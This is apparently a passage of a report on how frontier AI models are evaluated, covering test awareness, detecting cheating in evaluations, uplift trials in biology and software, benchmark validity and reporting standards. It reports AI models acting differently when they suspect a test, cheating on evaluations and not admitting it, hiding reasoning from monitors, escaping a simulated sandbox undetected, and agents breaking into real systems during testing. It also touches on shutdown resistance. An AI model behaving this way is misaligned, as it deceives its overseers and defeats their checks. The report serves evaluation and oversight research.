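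Anthropic's own figure, 43%, is the share of automated audit transcripts in which the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic got it. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10, with scores of 6 or more counting towards the figure. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's figure doesn't conflict with AISI's, because AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility of a test, whereas Anthropic counted those in which awareness seemed to make a difference.

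Anthropic said that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In the post, cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This is a fair complaint, because a reader who knows only that awareness is common can't tell whether to trust the safety results less, or by how much.

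A model that recognises a test may look safer than it is. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes experiments in which removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the talk, researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

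Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. When six models met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, all six did worse in tests than in similar situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

Telling the agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance, but describing the evaluation's purpose changed it substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

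A post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports the effect of adding one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Unlike a bare statement that this is a test, the line also hints at what the test measures. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

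### Why silence does not show unawareness

The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test in its answers or written reasoning. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less awareness unprompted but could still tell tests from deployment. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internals of an earlier Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning.

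Models can also do more and more thinking without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Noticing that a task looks artificial probably takes much less thought than solving these problems.

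Newer models are better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave topics out in ordinary use. But if models mention a test in fewer runs, the tests may have become more realistic, or the models may only have stopped mentioning them.

### What evaluators can require

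Evaluators first need to read the transcripts, since a final score doesn't show how the model got it. Asking the model is no substitute, because AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

Long agent runs produce too much text for people to read in full, so evaluators use language models to scan it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with scanners that flag too much, then refining their instructions as people review the results. CAISI's scanners were more reliable when they could compare the agent's work with the intended solution, and combining several scanners reduced the effect of occasional errors by any one scanner.

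The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should check scanners against human labels on a representative sample. That sample has to include transcripts the scanner cleared. CAISI confirmed only the flagged cases for its published counts of successful cheating, which removes false alarms but doesn't reveal what the scanner missed. The sample also has to be large, because if people read 100 randomly chosen cleared transcripts and find no cheating, the true rate among cleared transcripts could still be about 3%, ten times the rate CAISI reported for Cybench.

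Even a well-checked scanner can miss behaviour that leaves few signs. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that the model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

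Evaluators can prevent some cheating by restricting internet access during tests. When Scale AI, a company that tests models, blocked access to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline, and its cyber tests allow only software installation and access to approved sites. Blocking the internet doesn't remove answers that evaluators leave in the test environment by mistake. For example, CAISI once found a Cybench solution in a configuration file. Evaluators also need to state the rules clearly and count violations as failures, because otherwise models that follow the rules are at a disadvantage.

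Testing agents without internet access can make their scores too low, because real attackers have the internet. AISI had given agents internet access for this reason, but in a small number of runs they acted against real systems, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations that autumn. Evaluators who restrict access should report the restriction and limit their claims accordingly.

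More realistic tasks give the model fewer reasons to suspect a test. AISI built a tool that simulates deployment environments. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. This method covers what users ordinarily ask but misses situations that have never come up, including some of the most dangerous. Hobbhahn also warns that attempts to reduce models' awareness of being tested may only make that awareness less visible.

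Evaluators should disclose any test awareness they observe and discuss how it may have affected the results, as the International Network recommends. The most useful disclosure would include an experiment that changes the model's beliefs about the test and measures the effect on its behaviour. Outside evaluators often can't run experiments that alter a model's internal state. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that they need access to that internal state to deal with awareness that models don't express. Even with access, the methods are imperfect, because suppressing a feature inside the model may change more than its belief that it is being tested.

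### How far the bias can be measured

Some evaluators doubt that propensity tests can still support strong claims. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, thinks that traditional safety evaluations now provide much less information about models' alignment. Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often mentioned being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

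In one study, OpenAI measured the bias by having five of its models write new final replies to about 100,000 public conversations. A language model graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with their best estimates from real use. If a behaviour is consistently twice as common in a test as in real use, an evaluator can allow for the difference. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits.

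This approach works for common behaviour. If a model misleads users in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 should contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If it does something much worse in one conversation in a million, the sample will probably contain no cases. Evaluators also cannot assume that a correction carries over to the next model. The line about a benchmark barely affected Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths.

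The sceptics are therefore right to doubt the most serious claims, such as that a model would not sabotage its developer's work given a real opportunity. A clean test result is weak evidence for such a claim when the model suspects a test, and real use offers few comparable cases. But the sceptics are too pessimistic about tests of everyday conduct, because a developer can compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use and report the difference. Bad results need the same check, since all six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in tests than in real use.

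## Randomised trials and human baselines

The developer in the laboratory example could run a human uplift study to test directly whether its model "helps a novice do the work". Suppose it recruits 200 novices and asks each of them to get a common molecular biology technique to work at the bench. A computer randomly assigns 100 to an access group, which can use the model and the internet, and 100 to a control group, which can use only the internet. Everyone has the same materials and the same number of weeks. Assessors then check each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from, so their expectations can't affect the scores.

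If the novices had chosen their own group, the most motivated might have chosen the one with the model, and they would probably have done better even without it. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in motivation and talent between the groups. If the gap in success is too large to be due to chance, the developer can attribute it to the model.

### What 100 people per group can show

Suppose 30 of 100 people in the access group succeed and 20 of 100 in the control group. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The standard errors of the two success rates are 4.6 and 4.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.0²) ≈ 6.1 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 10 ± 12 points, which is consistent with the model doubling the success rate or making no difference.

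The developer needs about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16)/0.10², where 0.21 and 0.16 are the variances of a single person's result in each group. With 100 people per group, the chance of detecting the rise is below 40%.

If only 80 people in the access group used the model, comparing those 80 with the control group would bring back the problem of choice, because people who choose to use a model may differ from people who don't. The developer can instead compare the full groups as assigned. The access group had 10 more successes than the control group. If the model made the difference, all 10 came from the 80 people who used it, so the effect on users is 10/80, or 12.5 points. The margin grows in the same proportion, to ±15 points.

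This step assumes that being offered the model did not affect the 20 people who ignored it, and that nobody in the control group used it. If 10% of the control group did use it, the groups differ in use by 70 percentage points instead of 80, and the estimate becomes 10/0.7 ≈ 14 points.

Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting the comparison of assigned groups as the main result and the estimate for users as a check. For misuse, the estimate for users can matter more, since a determined attacker would presumably use the model.

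### Trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They mixed the two groups' samples before scoring them blind.

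Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have either cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

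There were signs that the model helped modestly. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The first comparison is safer because it keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group and counts dropouts as failures. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis pooling all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the low completion rates, estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

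Many readers took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) offered another explanation. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the correct DNA pieces, 12 of whom finished that task. But many had ordered several pieces and, according to their notebooks, used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate in the lab could therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%, and part of the failure came from the models' bad advice. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to how much a 2026 model would help.

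Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

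The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in design. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight benchmarks, and the researchers alternated their access to models instead of randomising it. The models gave no advantage on one virology task for which everyone received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, though they also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

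In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them, and the researchers had set their criteria for "material uplift" in advance. The graders rated the instruction in some model-assisted plans as comparable to an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks.

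One group in the Amazon study wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised a plan without the model, so the extra day could partly explain a better second draft. The comparison between people who wrote new plans with and without the model doesn't have this problem.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR tested the use of AI in ordinary professional work by randomising tasks instead of people (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Each developer worked under both conditions, which reduces the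 noise from differences between people, but 16 developers are a narrow basis for conclusions about others.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. An error this large is a strong argument against relying on users' own estimates. The result applies to tools from early 2025 and to developers working on large, mature projects they knew well, and the researchers warned against extending it to other settings or later models.

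In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers were now an estimated 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) calls this very weak evidence about the size of the change, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

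Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest, for a true saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the average saving on the remaining six is only about 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial. The problem probably affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

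METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to one condition for all their work. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but those unwilling to give up AI altogether would be even less likely to join.

### Problems that practitioners report

Other teams have had similar difficulties. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (RAND, March 2026), Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The practitioners discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. A study of that size with two equal groups would detect the 10-point gap in the earlier example less than a quarter of the time.

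The interviews produced nine kinds of problem and nine kinds of remedy. Four of the problems have a particularly direct effect on the comparison between groups.

| Problem | Effect on the result | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | Participants may receive different treatments | Keep a fixed version available for the whole study and record its settings |
| The tools used for comparison change | The same gain means different things in different studies | State what the control group could use and agree on standard sets of tools |
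| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Groups may be uneven, or unlike the people of interest | Measure skill first, balance it between groups and offer training |
| AI or its advice reaches the control group | The groups become more alike, which usually hides an effect | Block sites, supply restricted laptops, keep groups apart and let people admit violations without penalty |

Changing the model during a trial is less of a problem if everyone in the access group gets the new model at once. The comparison with the control group is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing service. Hong and colleagues deliberately added new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. This made the trial more like real use, but the result can't be attributed to any single model.

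The right comparison depends on the decision the trial will inform. A control group with only the internet shows what AI adds in total, whereas a group with the previous model shows what a new release adds. A series of trials that each compare a release with the previous model can miss a large cumulative change. If each of five releases raised novices' success by 4 percentage points and the developer's threshold for concern was a 5-point rise over the previous model, no release would cross it, although the total rise would be 20 points. It therefore seems wise to keep at least one comparison fixed over the years.

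Uneven skill in using AI remains a problem even after training. All participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of instruction, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Practitioners also pointed out that people improve with practice, so a trial of today's novices may be a poor guide to what they could do with the same model in a year or two.

Preventing leakage can conflict with realism. Large rewards for success would make participants more like motivated attackers, but would also give the control group a reason to cheat. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI for help. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

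Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so researchers can't blind them as they can in a drug trial. People may try harder because they expect AI to help, or give up sooner because they don't have it. Blinding the scorers doesn't remove this effect. Whether the effect is an error depends on the research question, since real users have expectations too.

The practitioners also suggested using companies' staged releases as natural experiments. If a company releases a product in one region a month before another for technical reasons, researchers can compare the two regions without recruiting anyone. This could work well for measuring effects on productivity, but it is much less useful for studying rare and hidden misuse.

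### Five principles and 33 guidelines

Kelly and colleagues turn this kind of advice into a checklist of 33 guidelines based on five principles. Four are the established kinds of validity: construct, internal, external and statistical conclusion validity. The fifth covers transparency, repeatability and verification. Each guideline includes practical steps, a reason and the stage of research at which it applies.

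Under these guidelines, researchers would register a protocol and a single main outcome before the trial, and measure participants' skills before assigning them to groups. The control group would use the same interface with the AI features removed, so that the effects of screen layout wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the model. Where people grade the work, at least two would grade a sample independently to check whether they agree. Researchers would also report harms, such as loss of skill, for both groups.

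The guidelines include a template for stating results, which makes overstatement easier to notice. Under this template, the laboratory trial's result would read roughly, "Among novices doing these tasks, assignment to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate by an estimated −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone." A full statement would add the uncertainty interval and say that any wider conclusion, such as "AI doesn't help novices make viruses", needs more evidence.

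Kelly and colleagues' most demanding guideline is that new claims about the effects of AI should have a *p*-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because early studies in a young field can set bad precedents. In the worked example, this would raise the number of people needed per group from about 290 to about 490.

The stricter threshold makes sense for a company that claims its product makes workers more productive. It is less suitable for a safety trial, because requiring stronger evidence makes a real danger easier to miss. As with two models' scores, it is better to check that the whole interval lies below a tolerable limit. The guidelines allow for this kind of test, but it also needs many participants. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, and they present the guidelines as a starting point for a standard.

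### What "better than experts" requires

A control group shows what people can do without the model. For a human baseline, people take the same test as the model, and their scores serve as a reference point. Claims that a model is "better than experts" or "superhuman" depend on such baselines.

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. Poor documentation is a serious fault even when the work was good, because readers can't judge a comparison without knowing who the people were and how they took the test. McCaslin and colleagues ask for these details in their reporting standard.

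Sampling error affects human baselines too. Suppose 12 biologists average 76% on the developer's 200 laboratory questions and the model scores 80%. If the biologists' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on their average is about ±6 points, so a different dozen biologists could easily have beaten the model. The developer also has to show that these 12 are experts in the techniques tested, since a good ecologist may know little about assembling DNA.

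When a developer claims that a model outperforms human experts, the test conditions have to match the claim. If the model can search the internet, make ten attempts and submit its best answer, while each biologist has 15 minutes and one attempt, the scores aren't a fair comparison of their knowledge. The developer should also say whether the model beat the average expert, the best one or a team. It also matters whether the experts could use AI, since many now use it at work.

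This wording matters in Zhang and colleagues' study, where novices with models beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult AI or colleagues. The study therefore supports a claim about experts working alone for up to half an hour per question, which is narrower than a claim that novices with AI outperform virologists.

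Even a fair comparison between a model and experts doesn't show how much the model helps a novice. On a molecular biology benchmark in the same study, the best model alone scored 49.2%, but novices with access to several models averaged 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

### When a trial is worth its cost

The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and its results appeared eight months after it began, when companies had already released newer models. A developer can't repeat this for every release, and it doesn't need a trial if quicker tests already settle the decision. If a model fails easy questions that any attacker would need to answer, despite serious efforts to elicit its best performance, a trial would probably add little. The same is true if the developer will apply its strongest safeguards whatever the result.

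A trial is most useful when a model does well on demanding benchmarks, the developer still doubts that this ability would help real people, and the result would change the safeguards. It is also more useful if researchers can learn something from it that still matters after the model is replaced. More than a year after the laboratory trial, Rodriguez and colleagues used its notebooks and transcripts to find errors in the models' advice.

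Surveys are cheaper than trials, and METR (2026) considers them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. They can show how people use AI and how much they think they gain from it, but the first developer trial showed that these self-estimates should not be treated as measurements.

No trial reproduces real misuse. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which an attacker would have to connect while avoiding detection. These differences may make the trial easier than a real attack, but an attacker might also have years to practise, a stronger motive, better models or a different method. A trial that finds no uplift with one method doesn't rule out uplift with others.

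A trial also measures average effects, whereas a catastrophe might require only one unusually capable person. If one novice in 200 could get decisive help from a model, a group of 77 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including such a person. Even if it did, one extra success would be indistinguishable from luck.

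## Reviews of published evaluations: what reports leave out and what they should contain

Reviewers can find out how common these faults are by reading many published evaluations and answering the same questions about each. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks this way. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out most of those that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522, and 29 experts rejected another 77 by hand.

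One expert answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability it targeted, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 46 papers. Their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

### Unclear constructs and missing margins of error

About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings. Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. A stated but contested definition is a fairly minor fault, because readers can object to it. The roughly 22% of papers with no definition are a bigger problem, because readers have to guess from the questions what the benchmark is meant to measure.

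Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers can calculate a rough margin of error themselves from a score and the number of questions.

The choice of questions is harder to fix. Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined set, and 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. For most benchmarks, the usual margin of error is therefore a weak guide to performance on new questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic easy because students sit it without a calculator, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. Adding more AIME questions would shrink the margin of error without revealing this weakness.

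About 53% of the reviewed papers offered some evidence of construct validity, such as using real programming tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't show the quality of developers' private safety tests.

### Agent tests with faulty scoring

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist and confirmed the faults it found with experiments. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes an agent if and only if it has done the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

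τ-bench's simulated airline help desk is the clearest case. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. The scorer also passed agents that did nothing, so an agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated tests missed too many cases. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, careless text matching added 5.2 points. WebArena also made some scores too low because its sites limited how often an agent could send requests, which stopped some agents from finishing their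 tasks.

Scoring errors can change rankings too. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified accepts some wrong fixes because its tests don't cover every case. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong.

The team chose popular benchmarks, so seven in ten is not an estimate for agent tests in general. But the faults went unnoticed in tests that leading developers were using, which is a reason to check less familiar tests at least as carefully. Two simple checks are to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail, and a reference solution, which should pass. Evaluators should also look into odd patterns, such as an agent that fails the easy tasks and passes the hard ones. Applying the team's full checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

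### The evidence for loss of control

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* applies validity criteria to research on a single risk. It covers 19 selected studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Some studies examined several properties, so the review includes 25 assessments.

Three reviewers scored each assessment for construct validity, external validity and content validity, which is how fully a test covers the property. They scored each as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and normally used the majority's score. If any score was "insufficient", they rated the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, they rated the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what the study had found, if at least two scores were "reasonable", and "weakly" plausible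 or implausible if fewer were. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property and considered how stricter or more lenient scoring would change the result.

| Property | Assessments | Judgement | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
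| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in its training reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
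| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that fits the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored "reasonable" for external validity, mostly because the settings were artificial. For example, in a study of whether 16 models would resist shutdown, the scenario made a harmful act the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal. A model that chose the harmful act may have been solving the problem it was given rather than trying to preserve itself.

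The reviewers often disagreed. All three gave the same score in 60% of cases, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. But they chose "proceed with caution" so often that reviewers picking scores at random with the same frequencies would have agreed about 64% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, the standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is only (0.73 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.24. The authors point out that kappa is harsh when one category dominates, and that another measure gives 0.67. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but a scheme in which 79% of the scores are the same does little to separate strong studies from weak ones.

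The review also lags behind current models because its search for studies ended in August 2025. AISI's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 show that its judgement on situational awareness is out of date, at least for recognising tests. The review may also be biased in the other direction because it favoured influential papers, which tend to report striking results.

Better studies could raise some of these ratings, but probably not all. For example, nobody can responsibly test whether a model can copy itself across the real internet by letting it try. A regulator that waited for evidence with high external validity might therefore never act on the most dangerous properties. The paper recommends more realistic tests, monitoring after release and independent evaluators.

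### What a report should contain

Reviewers can judge a test only if its report gives enough detail. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that developers' studies of harmful uplift differ too much in their tasks, criteria and reporting for anyone to compare them meaningfully. It also criticises small samples and missing control conditions in studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to fix the reporting part of this problem for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its first version, from August 2025, has 28 criteria in six parts. Twenty-three experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies commented on drafts. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it gives only the required minimum. The table shows the six parts with invented,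 shortened entries for the developer's 200 laboratory questions.

| Part | Criteria | Inadequate entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | We tested knowledge of biology. | The test concerns novices with about $15,000 who lack laboratory skills. Before testing, we decided that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A typical question is printed below. |
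| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Experts wrote the questions. | There are 200 questions with four options each. Two microbiologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. We dropped questions on which they disagreed. |
| Elicitation | 3 | We used custom prompts. | We tested the released model and a version trained not to refuse, without web access, at temperature 1.0 and with up to 16,000 tokens per answer. The prompts are printed below. |
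| Model performance | 3 | The model scored 80%. | The model scored 80% in one run (95% interval 74.5% to 85.5%). With web access it scored 86%. |
| Baseline | 5 | The model is close to expert level. | Twelve molecular biologists from three universities averaged 76%, give or take 6 points. They had four hours and the internet, but no AI. |
| Interpretation | 5 | The results raised no concerns. | The score is above 60%, so we will run a trial with novices. Below 60%, we would have kept the ordinary safeguards. Staff had two weeks to consider the results, and one of eight disagreed. |

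Many tests need people or a language model to grade the answers. If people do the grading, the report should give their qualifications, say whether they knew which answers came from a model, and state how often they agreed with each other. If a language model does it, the report should name the model, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. Automated graders can favour answers from their own family of models.

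For open-ended tests, McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to usually be the most useful results, because one dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. An earlier model is the obvious choice, but small changes between successive models can add up to a large change that no single comparison shows.

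The criteria on interpretation cover information that readers can't work out from a score. Developers should say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how much they expect performance to improve over the next three to six months, and how long their staff had to consider the results. In some past releases, staff had only days or hours.

STREAM grades how well a report documents a test, not how good the test is. If 120 of the developer's 200 questions concern a single technique, the test is too narrow, but a developer that discloses this can still get full marks. A developer with a much better test will get few marks if it publishes only the score. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

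### Scores for three model reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, the three authors settled disagreements together, and each company could comment on its scores.

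Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report met the other seven. Among other omissions, none included an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

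Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The o3 report used a form of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question has one correct option. On this form, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. The test's creators recommend a harder form, in which the model has to pick out every correct option, and on that form o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. They published this recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Still, it would have helped if the report had said that the easier form might hide differences between the models.

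The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder form of the test than the model did. This is why STREAM asks developers to report differences between the human and model versions of a test.

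These were three of the most detailed reports available at the time, so the industry probably disclosed less than they suggest. They are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. The scores are therefore better evidence of which details developers tend to leave out than of how any company reports now.

### Gaps across the public record

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) covers far more results in much less depth. The team built software that collects published scores and matches them with information about the models and benchmarks. The software covered 101,843 results, 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

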